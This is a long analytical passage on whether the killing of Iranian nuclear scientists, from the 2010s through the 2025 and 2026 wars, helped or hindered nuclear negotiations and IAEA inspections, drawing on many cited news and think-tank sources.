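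The election cannot be the whole explanation, because Khamenei had approved the secret talks while Ahmadinejad was still president. But the open talks under Ahmadinejad had made no progress. The April 2013 round in Almaty, a month after Burns went to Muscat, ended with the two sides far apart and no further meeting scheduled. Rouhani's new team presented a different proposal in September and reached an accord two months later.

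Under that accord, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20%, began diluting half its stock of that material, halted work on a reactor at Arak and let inspectors in more often. It received limited sanctions relief. The accord also provided that a final deal would include some enrichment in Iran. Enrichment and sanctions were the two issues that had blocked the Istanbul talks in 2011, so movement on both is enough to explain why talks succeeded in 2013, without assuming that the killings forced Iran to the table or that anger over them had kept it away.

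The killings most likely did some harm to the negotiations, but the other forces outweighed it. The killings soured the meeting in Geneva and gave Iran a grievance to use against the IAEA. It is almost as plausible that they made little difference to the outcome, since it is difficult to show that they delayed an agreement by even a month. The claim that they helped has the least support. Private Iranian records could change this judgement, particularly if they showed that officials resisted talks because of the deaths, or accepted limits because they had lost people they could not replace.

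### Scientists at the negotiating table

Salehi was the head of Iran's atomic agency when the bomb killed Shahriari. Within about two years, he was foreign minister and was helping to start secret talks with a government that Ahmadinejad had publicly blamed for killing scientists. He returned to the atomic agency under Rouhani and rejoined the nuclear negotiating team in 2015, as MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media, notes.

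Salehi was a nuclear engineer with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His American counterpart, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, was a physicist who had taught there while Salehi was a student. In 2015 they worked through the technical terms while the foreign ministers handled the politics. In Lausanne that March, Salehi told reporters that only one or two technical issues remained. Moniz joined the final round in Vienna in June.

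The Americans wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Halving the number of centrifuges roughly doubles that time. Cutting the stock of low-enriched uranium also lengthens it, because much of the work of enriching that uranium to weapons grade has already been done. Negotiators who understood these effects could trade one limit against another, letting Iran keep more of what it valued while preserving the one-year minimum. Under the deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps, and the deal held until the United States left it in 2018.

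Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Abbas Milani, who directs Iranian studies at Stanford, argued that killing nuclear scientists makes the danger of nuclear war harder to reduce, according to *Hecker & Milani*, a summary by CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre. They consider threats against scientists morally indefensible whoever makes them, and point out that Iran's own government had intimidated and imprisoned its scientists for decades. They also argue on practical grounds that experts from different countries need to work together to deal with nuclear risks, and that killings remove those experts and discourage the free exchange of ideas.

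Salehi's part in the talks supports Hecker and Milani's view, since a campaign that had killed or frightened off people like him could have deprived both sides of a negotiator. The killings before 2015 did not do this, and none of the four dead men is known to have had a role in the talks. Hecker and Milani also did not think that scientific contact could settle everything. They had proposed their own way out of the stalemate during the JCPOA talks. In *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal*, Hecker and Milani (2025) wrote that Khamenei's government had refused to give up enrichment, which was a political choice.

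The loss of scientific contact is easier to see. Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari had both represented Iran at SESAME, a research centre in Jordan and one of the few scientific projects with both Iran and Israel as members.

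## The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and the failed revival of the deal, 2020–2022

The JCPOA was close to collapse before anyone killed another Iranian nuclear scientist. President Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from it in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, then began breaking them in steps that it said it would reverse if the other parties met their commitments. In September 2020 Joe Biden, Trump's election opponent, promised Tehran "a credible path back to diplomacy", according to the timeline in The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. Soon after Biden won the election of 3 November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, declared that there must be no return to the previous agreement. On 27 November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran.

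Fakhrizadeh had run the Amad Plan, the project behind Iran's possible weapons work until 2003, and he later headed the defence ministry's research organisation. Netanyahu had named him at a 2018 press conference about nuclear files that Israeli agents stole from Tehran. Intelligence officials said there was little doubt that Israel was behind the killing, according to a news analysis in the NZ Herald. Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

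Fakhrizadeh's role in the nuclear programme by 2020 is unclear. Farzan Sabet, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, expected his death to have a limited effect because the ministry had plenty of staff and its knowledge did not depend on one man. Sabet's article *How the assassination of an Iranian scientist could affect nuclear negotiations* (Almendron) adds that Fakhrizadeh was believed to have had some part in the earlier nuclear talks, for which Iran honoured him. Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations called the programme "clearly damaged" but likely to move forward (*What's the Fallout From the Killing of a Top Iranian Nuclear Scientist?*). Over the next year, Iran enriched uranium to a higher level than ever before. This is little guide to progress in weapons design, the work he was best known for, but it shows that his death did not hold back the part of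 the programme that diplomats were trying to limit.

### A bill that was already moving

Two days after the killing, Iran's parliament voted to fast-track a bill that would expand the nuclear programme. Of the 246 members present, 232 voted for the motion, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). Parliament passed the bill itself on 1 December, and the Guardian Council, which vets legislation, approved it the next day. International Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022) states that the killing led parliament to adopt the law.

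But most of the law had been drafted before Fakhrizadeh died. Henry Rome, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*, cites a legislative history from parliament's research centre that traces the bill to June 2020. Parliament approved a draft in early November. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iranian Parliament Approves Bill Specifying Increased Uranium Enrichment*, dated 5 November 2020, lists the main terms, including enrichment to 20% and an end to extra inspections if Europe did not restore banking relations that would let Iran sell oil. A committee was still reviewing the bill's articles after that vote, according to Radio Farda's *Majlis to Oblige Government to Enrich Uranium up to 20%*.

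The killing therefore sped up the bill more than it changed its content. Rome concludes that it accelerated approval, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* calls this likely. The deadline for enriching to 20% may also have changed. The November version gave the government two months to start, while the final text, translated in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, says it must start immediately. With two months, President Hassan Rouhani, who opposed the law, could have waited until Biden was in office to start.

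It is harder to say whether the bill would have passed without the killing. Parliament rarely decided nuclear policy, which belonged to the Supreme National Security Council, where the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had the final say. According to IranWire, the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, later said that he and Rouhani had attended a meeting at which Khamenei ordered parliament to pass the bill. IranWire does not give the date of that meeting. If Khamenei gave the order before the killing on 27 November, the bill would have passed anyway, but if he gave it afterwards, the killing may have persuaded him.

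In its official explanation, a note to the IAEA published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran blamed Israel for Fakhrizadeh's death but treated it as part of the background, and gave the American withdrawal and the return of sanctions as the root causes. Iran had a legal reason to do so, because the JCPOA allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, but not in response to a murder by a country outside the deal. Members of parliament were less careful, and cited the killing alongside sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant and the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020.

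### What the law required, and what Iran did

The law took effect on 25 December 2020. Before then, Iran had been enriching uranium to about 4.5%, slightly above the JCPOA's limit of 3.67%, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. On 31 December, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 20% to comply with the law, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Most of the dates and amounts below come from Crisis Group and from the IAEA's longer report of the same title, dated 23 February 2021.

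| Requirement | Deadline | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| Make 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year | Start immediately | Began on 4 January 2021 at Fordow |
| Raise monthly output of enriched uranium by 500 kg | Start immediately | Held under 2,500 kg in total that November |
| Enrich with 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a faster model | Three months | Had 348 enriching at the main Natanz plant on 21 February |
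| Open a uranium metal plant in Isfahan | Five months | Made 3.6 grams in a laboratory on 6 February |
| Bring a heavy-water reactor at Arak into operation | Timetable within a month | Had not started building to the original design by the end of 2021 |
| Stop inspections beyond Iran's basic safeguards agreement unless oil and banking restrictions ended | Two months | Stopped them on 23 February |

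The last requirement affected the negotiations most directly, because it gave Biden about five weeks from his inauguration to lift sanctions before inspectors lost access. Two days before the deadline, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, flew to Tehran and negotiated a stopgap. Iran still stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, but cameras would keep recording for up to three months, and the agency would see the footage only if the parties revived the deal. Many members of parliament thought this broke the law. The government renewed the arrangement in May anyway, and it expired on 24 June.

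The law also made it less clear how Iran would return to its old limits. It required the government to report to parliament once the other parties had fully removed sanctions, including those over Iran's military programmes and human rights. The JCPOA provided relief only from nuclear-related sanctions, so the United States could have rejoined the deal and complied with it fully without meeting parliament's terms.

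### What Rouhani said the law cost

Rouhani said in December 2020 that his government considered the bill "detrimental to the process of diplomatic activities" (quoted by International Crisis Group). In July 2021, a few weeks before he left office, he told his cabinet that an agreement to lift the sanctions had been possible as early as March, but that the law had prevented it (Iran International's *Rouhani Rues Missed Chance Over Iran Nuclear Deal And Lifting Sanctions*). He repeated this a year later, and by 2024 he was calling the law "the worst in the history of the Islamic Republic of Iran" (Iran International's *Iran Stripped of $300 Billion in Oil Revenues Under Sanctions*, 2024).

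He clearly believed that the law would do harm, since he objected to it before there was any failure to blame on it. His claim that a deal was possible by March is much weaker. The talks in Vienna began only in April, and Soghom (2022) points out in *Iran's Ex-President Says He Could Have Made A Nuclear Deal In 2021* that a deal by March would mean the two governments had already reached an understanding. Their public positions suggest they had not. On 7 February Biden said he would not lift sanctions to bring Iran back to negotiations, and on 28 February Rouhani's own government turned down an informal meeting that the EU had offered to host.

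There is better evidence that the law obstructed a deal that summer. Iran International's *Iran National Security Council Refused Draft Nuclear Deal* reports that on 20 July Rouhani's spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said a committee of the Supreme National Security Council had found a draft from Vienna incompatible with the law. A spokesman for the council's secretariat replied that there had been no agreement to reject, because the United States and some Europeans were still blocking important points. Both spokesmen had a motive for their accounts, since the outgoing government wanted credit for a deal that others had stopped and the council did not want to be blamed for stopping it.

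Rome doubts that the law constrained anyone. He shows that two governments ignored parts of it when they wanted to, with the council's approval, and also expanded the programme in ways it did not require. His argument is convincing for the Iranian state as a whole, because Khamenei could overrule parliament, but less so for Rouhani's negotiators. The law threatened officials who failed to carry it out with criminal penalties, and the negotiators' rivals could cite it against any compromise. It therefore probably narrowed what Rouhani could offer, even if Khamenei could have widened it again.

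Abolfazl Amouei, a member of parliament who supported the law, argued that it had improved the programme and put the Western powers under time pressure, according to the Financial Tribune. The law may have made Washington hurry a little, but it also gave the negotiators more to undo once they met.

### Why the Vienna talks failed

Iran and the remaining parties to the deal met in Vienna on 6 April 2021, just over four months after the killing. The Americans took part indirectly, because Iran would not meet them. When the first round ended on 9 April, the Russian ambassador reported initial progress.

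On 11 April an explosion cut the power at Natanz and destroyed thousands of centrifuges, according to an Iranian official. Zarif blamed Israel but said Iran would not let the sabotage affect the talks. Two days later Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The December law did not require this, although the government cited a vague clause about meeting the country's needs for uranium enriched above 20%. Iran's most alarming advance of 2021 was therefore a response to an attack on machines, and attributing it to Fakhrizadeh's death would greatly exaggerate the killing's effect.

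The same goes for some of the trouble over inspections. In June 2021 a small drone hit a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and damaged two of the IAEA's four cameras there. Iran refused for months to let the agency replace them, complaining that the IAEA had not condemned the sabotage. A senior IAEA official feared that Iran had made more than 100 advanced centrifuges unobserved in the meantime. Sabet had warned that the killing would deepen Iran's distrust of the agency and give Tehran an excuse for secrecy. Cooperation did get worse, but the dispute over the cameras was about the Karaj attack rather than the killing.

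Diplomacy continued through most of this. On 19 May the EU's coordinator, Enrique Mora, wrote that an agreement was "shaping up", and Crisis Group judged that the six rounds up to June had produced the broad outline of a satisfactory compromise. Then Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a hardline cleric, as president, and the talks stopped for five months. When they resumed on 29 November, Raisi's negotiators withdrew concessions that Rouhani's team had made, and European diplomats complained that Iran was "walking back almost all of the difficult compromises". In mid-December a senior American official said the talks were at best back where they had been in June.

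The hardest dispute to resolve was over guarantees. Before returning to Vienna, Iran demanded that the United States admit it was wrong to leave the deal, lift at once all the sanctions imposed since then, and guarantee that no later administration would leave again. The United States could not credibly give that guarantee because Biden could not bind his successor, so the commitment problem was on the American side. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Revealed* (2021), the White House would not even commit to staying in the deal for the rest of Biden's term.

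In its three demands, Iran asked for protection from American sanctions but not for an end to assassinations, even though it had three recent attacks to complain about and Sabet had raised the question of how the parties might shield a deal from sabotage by outsiders. This suggests that fear of further killings was not what kept Iran from agreeing to a deal.

By March 2022 the negotiators had settled most of the technical issues. On 5 March Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, demanded a written guarantee that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran (The Iran Primer). Six days later the EU paused the talks with a final text "essentially ready". The largest remaining obstacle was the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, according to The Iran Primer's *After Long Delay, U.S.-Iran Talks in Qatar Falter*. Trump had listed them in 2019,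 after he left the deal, and The Intercept (2022) argues that he did so to stop a successor from reviving the deal. In March 2022 Iran's foreign minister said that senior Guards officers did not want the listing to block an agreement. After a backlash at home, he denied having meant that Iran would drop its demand for the listing to be removed.

Indirect talks in Qatar in June and Vienna in August did not resolve the disagreements, and by December the United States and Europe had informally given up, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

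The strongest argument that the killing mattered is that it may have delayed the talks. If the six rounds under Rouhani came close to a deal and then ran out of time, a delay of a month or two might have been decisive. The law did add to the negotiators' work, since by April they had to deal with 20% enrichment, uranium metal and reduced inspections. But the wait before April came mainly from an argument over who should move first, which could have started without the killing. Responsible Statecraft also blames Biden for seeking more concessions early in 2021 when he could have closed a deal with Rouhani. It seems more likely than not that the talks would have failed even if Fakhrizadeh had lived, though they came so close that nobody can be very confident.

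### What analysts expected

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment thought the killing was meant more to embarrass Iran's government and keep it from negotiating with Biden than to stop a bomb. He hoped Iran's leaders would resist the provocation, but thought this would take "a lot of luck and discipline" (Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*). Takeyh agreed that diplomacy had become harder, but still expected Iran to accept talks on returning to the original deal. He thought the progress of those talks and the June election would decide which faction in Tehran prevailed. Robert Malley, who had helped negotiate the JCPOA and then led Crisis Group, doubted that the killing would end diplomacy, because most of the influential people in Tehran wanted to wait for Biden. Two months later Biden appointed him Iran envoy.

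Takeyh and Malley were right about the next few months. Iran did not give Trump a pretext for war before he left office, and it joined the talks in Vienna. Takeyh's remark about the election holds up especially well. The American Conservative's *Israel Tries to Kill the Nuclear Deal* predicted that the killing might help a hardliner win the presidency. A hardliner did win, but this is poor evidence that the killing caused the result, because Rouhani could not run for a third term and hardliners had already done well in the parliamentary election early in 2020. The article also says that they had benefited enormously from the American withdrawal.

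None of these forecasts gave much weight to the bill, though it had been public for weeks. Sabet, writing after it passed, saw it as another reversible step in the pressure Iran had been applying since 2019. Iran could dilute its uranium and unplug centrifuges, but it would keep what it had learned about running the advanced ones, so the old deal became less valuable to Washington as the talks went on. In January 2022 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned that Iran was gaining so much expertise that even the JCPOA's full restrictions would soon no longer restore the deal's benefits.

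### Was the killing meant to spoil the talks?

Stedman's definition of a spoiler requires a peace process to attack, and in November 2020 there was barely one. The JCPOA still existed on paper, but the United States had left it and Biden had only promised to return. Perkovich's account describes something slightly different, an attack meant to stop talks from starting. Broadening the theory to cover this would make it easy to call almost any attack on a rival's programme spoiling, because some politician usually hopes to negotiate.

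The timing and Netanyahu's open opposition to the deal fit Perkovich's view, but they also fit a simpler motive, that Israel wanted Fakhrizadeh dead because it feared a bomb. In that case, the last weeks of a friendly American administration were a good time to act, since Biden would probably have objected. The operation was probably in preparation before Americans voted. Telling the two motives apart would require knowing whether Israel had passed up an earlier chance to kill him, or what its leaders said when they approved the date.

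Perkovich argued that one death was unlikely to slow the programme much, so the attackers must have had another aim. That follows only if they also expected the death to have little effect. Netanyahu believed that Iran still had a secret weapons programme, run by Fakhrizadeh, and may have expected his death to do real damage. Sabet lists provoking a war, crippling secret defence projects and obstructing the JCPOA as possible motives, and notes that the attackers could have had more than one.

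The wider pattern of attacks does not settle whether they were meant to disrupt the talks either. An attacker with that aim would be expected to strike when talks were going well. The April 2021 explosion at Natanz came two days after a promising first round, but the Karaj attack came three days after the sixth round had ended, when Iran had already elected a new president. An earlier explosion at Natanz, in July 2020, happened when no talks were under way.

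The case allows a rough test of Kydd and Walter's finding that an attack does the most harm when the victims think the other side's moderates could have prevented it. Biden had not yet taken office when Fakhrizadeh was killed, so Iran could learn little from the killing about whether he was sincere. By April 2021 he was president, and an American ally had apparently sabotaged Natanz during his negotiations. If Kydd and Walter are right, the sabotage should have hurt the talks more than the killing did. Iran did respond more sharply, enriching uranium to 60% within days, but its negotiators were back in Vienna on 15 April, four days after the explosion.

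## The killing of Iranian scientists in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on Friday 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Muscat. In the twelve-day war that followed, Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists than had died in all the earlier attacks combined.

The Muscat meeting would have been the sixth round of indirect talks since Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Oman had been mediating since 12 April, and the fifth round took place on 23 May, according to Rudaw's *Next round of Iran-US nuclear talks canceled*. Trump had given Iran 60 days to accept a deal, and the deadline passed on 12 June.

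Israel had previously killed Iranian scientists one at a time and had never admitted it. In 2025, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) announced within a day that the opening strikes had killed nine scientists, and published their names. Israel was also bombing nuclear plants, missile launchers and military commanders, and it used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists.

### A meeting that was partly a deception

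*Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), a Washington Post investigation that relies heavily on unnamed officials, reports that Israel had already decided to strike, that Washington knew, and that the diplomacy planned for that weekend was a ruse. Officials from both countries also encouraged reports of a rift between them, which helped keep Iran unprepared. The earlier rounds of talks may have been sincere, since Trump wanted to give diplomacy a chance while planning for war in case it failed.

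If this account is right, the Americans did not expect the meeting to settle anything, so the attack did not ruin a promising one. By Kydd and Walter's reasoning, the damage to later talks could be greater. Washington had helped plan the attack and used the negotiations as cover, so Iran had good reason to doubt the next American invitation.

Iran called the talks "meaningless" on the day of the attack, and Oman cancelled the round on 14 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran says nuclear talks with US meaningless after Israel attack* (2025). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said continuing the talks was unjustifiable while Israeli attacks persisted. He was objecting to the whole war, of which the deaths of scientists were a small part.

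The Trump administration still made Iran a secret offer, dated 15 June, which Qatari diplomats delivered. The United States would lift all its sanctions if Iran stopped supporting Hezbollah and Hamas and replaced its enrichment plants with facilities that could not enrich uranium. Mekhennet and colleagues report that Iran rejected these terms shortly afterwards and that Trump then authorised American strikes. The rejection is some evidence that the killings had not frightened Iran's leaders into giving up more than they had in the 2015 deal, which let Iran keep some enrichment, though few governments would accept such terms during a bombing campaign.

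### How many scientists died

Published counts of the scientists killed range from nine to about twenty. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, gave one count in an interview carried by Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The most detailed count is in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that has studied Iran's nuclear programme for years.

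| Count | Source and date | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Israeli military, 14 June 2025 | Senior scientists and experts killed in the opening strikes |
| At least 14 | Ambassador Zarka, 23 June 2025 | Physicists and nuclear engineers |
| 11 | Israeli military, later list | Senior scientists killed during the whole war |
| 19 | Institute for Science and International Security | The eleven, plus eight people named in Iranian media |

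The list of eleven must date from the end of the war or later, because it includes a man who died on 24 June. Zarka's figure is earlier but larger, perhaps because he included people whom the military did not consider senior. The count of nineteen includes eight more people than the list, but the Institute for Science and International Security found no evidence linking those eight to Iran's weapons organisations. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an artificial intelligence expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

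In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, the defence analyst Dino Garner writes of "dozens" of dead weapons scientists but later puts the toll at about twenty. Eleven is the safest figure for scientists with known links to weapons work.

The strikes aimed at scientists also killed many other people. The Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of these strikes. An Iranian government spokesperson said the whole war had killed 1,062 people in Iran, and an Israeli general said Iranian strikes had killed 31 people in Israel.

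### Are weapons scientists civilians?

International humanitarian law forbids intentionally killing civilians, but this protection does not cover members of the armed forces, or civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. The dispute is over whether either exception applies to someone who designs a weapon that does not yet exist.

Zarka said Israel had killed the men for their personal part in creating a nuclear weapon, not for knowing physics. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, calls them legitimate targets because they were helping to arm a government that has consistently called for Israel's elimination. He adds that German and Japanese leaders would not have hesitated to kill Manhattan Project scientists. That is probably true, but what governments at war will do does not help settle what the law allows.

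Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said the dead had no military affiliation, according to Iran International. In the PBS Frontline documentary *Strike on Iran* (2026), he called them university lecturers. Ten of the eleven held university posts, but the Institute for Science and International Security links all eleven to SPND, the defence ministry research body that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh had led, and identifies six as senior managers there.

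The link to SPND makes Eslami's description hard to accept, but it does not prove the Israeli case, since defence ministries employ many civilians. Neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed that Iran had begun to build a bomb, which makes it harder to argue that its designers were taking a direct part in hostilities. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law at Emory University, thought in June 2025 that outsiders lacked the facts to judge the scientists' roles or Israel's intelligence. Even if the scientists were lawful targets, Israel still had to avoid excessive harm to their families and neighbours.

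The legal question affects diplomacy because Iran wants the IAEA to condemn the killings. On the first day of the war, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and cited resolutions of the agency's General Conference. The passage he quoted protects facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" and does not mention the people who work in them.

Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, claimed to have similar files on 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, with their names and addresses, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. He said Iran had also passed the coordinates of Israeli military sites to its missile units, which struck some of them in June 2025. This does not show that Iran targeted Israeli scientists, or that it chose any target to avenge its own.

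### How the inspectors lost access

The IAEA itself stopped inspections when the bombing began, to protect its staff, with Iran's agreement. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspections would therefore have stopped that month even if no scientist had been killed.

An Iranian law kept the inspectors out afterwards. Parliament passed it on 25 June, the day after the fighting ended, and it came into force on 2 July. State television said cooperation would remain suspended until Iran had guarantees for the security of its nuclear facilities "and scientists" (Stockdale, 2025, *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency*). A spokesman for the council that vets Iranian legislation gave the same condition and added respect for Iran's sovereignty and territorial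 integrity (China Daily, 2025).

Iran's 2025 law made the safety of scientists a formal condition for inspections, though it also required the safety of the plants. No earlier case links killings and inspections so directly. After the killings of 2010 to 2012, Iran complained about the IAEA but kept admitting its inspectors. Parliament passed the December 2020 law faster because of Fakhrizadeh's death, but that law tied inspections to sanctions.

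The law bans new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the agency, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*. But it lets the Supreme National Security Council decide when the conditions have been met, so the government can readmit inspectors without going back to parliament. It admitted them to the Bushehr power plant that August.

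Iran's complaints about the IAEA also became more serious. In 2011 Iranian officials accused it of exposing scientists by publishing their names. In July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of parliament alleged that Grossi had given scientists' names to Israel, and said Iran would no longer let him enter the country (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). Whether or not the allegation is true, a government that believes it will be reluctant to give inspectors anyone's name.

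Concern for scientists explains only part of what Iran has done since, because it has also stopped inspectors from checking material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes of June 2025 did not touch. In the months before the report, inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr site, which accounts for three of the 13. Weighing uranium in an undamaged laboratory would not expose any physicist's name, but it could show an enemy where to bomb. Fear of another air campaign therefore explains the wider refusal better than fear for scientists does. Iran may also be withholding access to use it in bargaining.

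### From Cairo to Geneva

Iran and the IAEA spent the summer of 2025 trying to agree on how inspections might resume. In August Iran proposed that the agency request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For the bombed sites, Iran offered a report within a month of an agreement, after which the two sides would negotiate again. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its existing obligations, but that the agency would adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns as far as those obligations allowed.

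On 9 September, less than three months after the killings, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo that covered all of Iran's declared facilities and nuclear material. But by 12 November Iran had not taken any steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal to restore the United Nations sanctions it had lifted, and these returned in late September. Araghchi said their return had removed the basis of the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding access and information, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day. Araghchi blamed the Europeans and the vote. He may have left out other reasons, but the sanctions and the resolution are enough to explain the timing.

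American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* quotes an IAEA report from that time, which said that success in the talks would have a "positive impact" on inspections. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. It was the second time in nine months that bombing had begun while the United States was negotiating with Iran.

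### The war of 2026 and the suspected plot against negotiators

The new war began on 28 February with an Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Garner reports that Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, also died. Jabal Amelian's death fits the definition of scientist targeting if Israel meant to stop weapons work, but Khamenei's does not, because he was a head of state with authority over the army, the courts and the rest of the government. Killing Khamenei would have far larger political effects than killing a scientist, and they would mostly be unrelated to the loss of scientific expertise.

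Israeli airstrikes also killed Ali Larijani, who led the Supreme National Security Council, and Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister, while both were involved in negotiations with the United States, according to The New York Times' *US officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (2026). The Trump administration had hoped to deal with officials like them because they seemed more pragmatic than their colleagues. Their deaths did not prevent a ceasefire on 8 April, though they may have made it harder to reach.

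After the ceasefire, American officials feared that Israel might kill Iran's two main negotiators, Araghchi and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. In March the administration had learned that at least Ghalibaf was on an Israeli target list, and had asked Israel to refrain. Once serious negotiations started in April, officials believed that an attempt to kill either man would end the talks and restart the war. They asked other countries in the region to warn Iran.

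Before a meeting with Vice President JD Vance in Islamabad, Iran asked the United States, through Pakistani and Qatari intermediaries, to guarantee that Israel would not act against its delegation. Pakistani fighter jets escorted the delegation's plane. On the way home, Iranian security forces told the crew that Israel planned to attack the plane. The crew cut the flight short and landed at Mashhad, and the delegation drove about eight hours to Tehran.

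The evidence for a plot is limited. The New York Times relied on current and former American officials, who thought that Israel might be planning an attack, and on Iranian officials, who had an obvious interest in the story. Israel's embassy in Washington declined to comment. Both negotiators were senior members of a government that Israel had been trying to overthrow, so Israel may have put them on a target list during the war for that reason, not to wreck the talks. If Israel did intend to kill them after April, the plan would fit Stedman's description of an outside spoiler better than any of the earlier attacks, because by then there was a real peace process to destroy.

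The American response made sense in Kydd and Walter's terms. If Israel had killed Araghchi in April, Iran would probably have assumed American complicity, as it had good reason to after June 2025. By sending a warning beforehand, the United States gave Iran some evidence that it wanted the negotiators alive. The warning was more credible than a later denial would have been, because it risked a quarrel with Israel. Iran's request for a guarantee is evidence that fear of attack had itself become an obstacle, and there was little sign of this in the talks of 2013 or 2021. However, Iran feared for its negotiators, and the request did not concern scientists.

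Both men survived, and on 18 June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. There is no way to know whether the warnings saved the talks, because nobody knows whether Israel would otherwise have struck.

### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The memorandum gave the two governments until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). They missed the deadline. American officials had said the talks were narrowing down four nuclear issues, but new strikes followed (The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*).

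In the autumn, Vance proposed direct talks in a letter to Mohsen Rezaei, who now leads the council that Larijani once ran. On 31 October, Araghchi called the letter positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 9 November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) still described Trump as hopeful about diplomacy. Three days later, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on crime and corruption in American cities. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) adds that Rezaei's growing role has left Americans unsure who leads Iran's negotiating team.

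Inspections were also stalled. In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks, "particularly targeting its nuclear facilities". It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The reward is a reason to worry about informers and leaks, and so perhaps about the safety of staff, but the threats Iran named first were against its facilities.

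At the IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Neither side has formally abandoned diplomacy. On 5 December Araghchi told a conference in Doha that some American and Iranian demands overlapped, and that Iran was asking for what the June memorandum already set out (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). In an interview reported the next day, he said the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking smaller steps that would allow technical talks about those demands. The two sides had a memorandum and some contact through mediators, but the deadline had passed without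 a nuclear agreement.

### Did Iran lose knowledge it cannot replace?

The best argument that the killings caused a long delay is that they removed people with practical experience. The eleven scientists on the Israeli list were 60 on average, and nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons project of the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that in such a secretive programme, probably only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to work together. Israel also destroyed laboratories and a copy of the project's archive, so a successor would have fewer records to learn from. The threats against other scientists could make successors harder to recruit.

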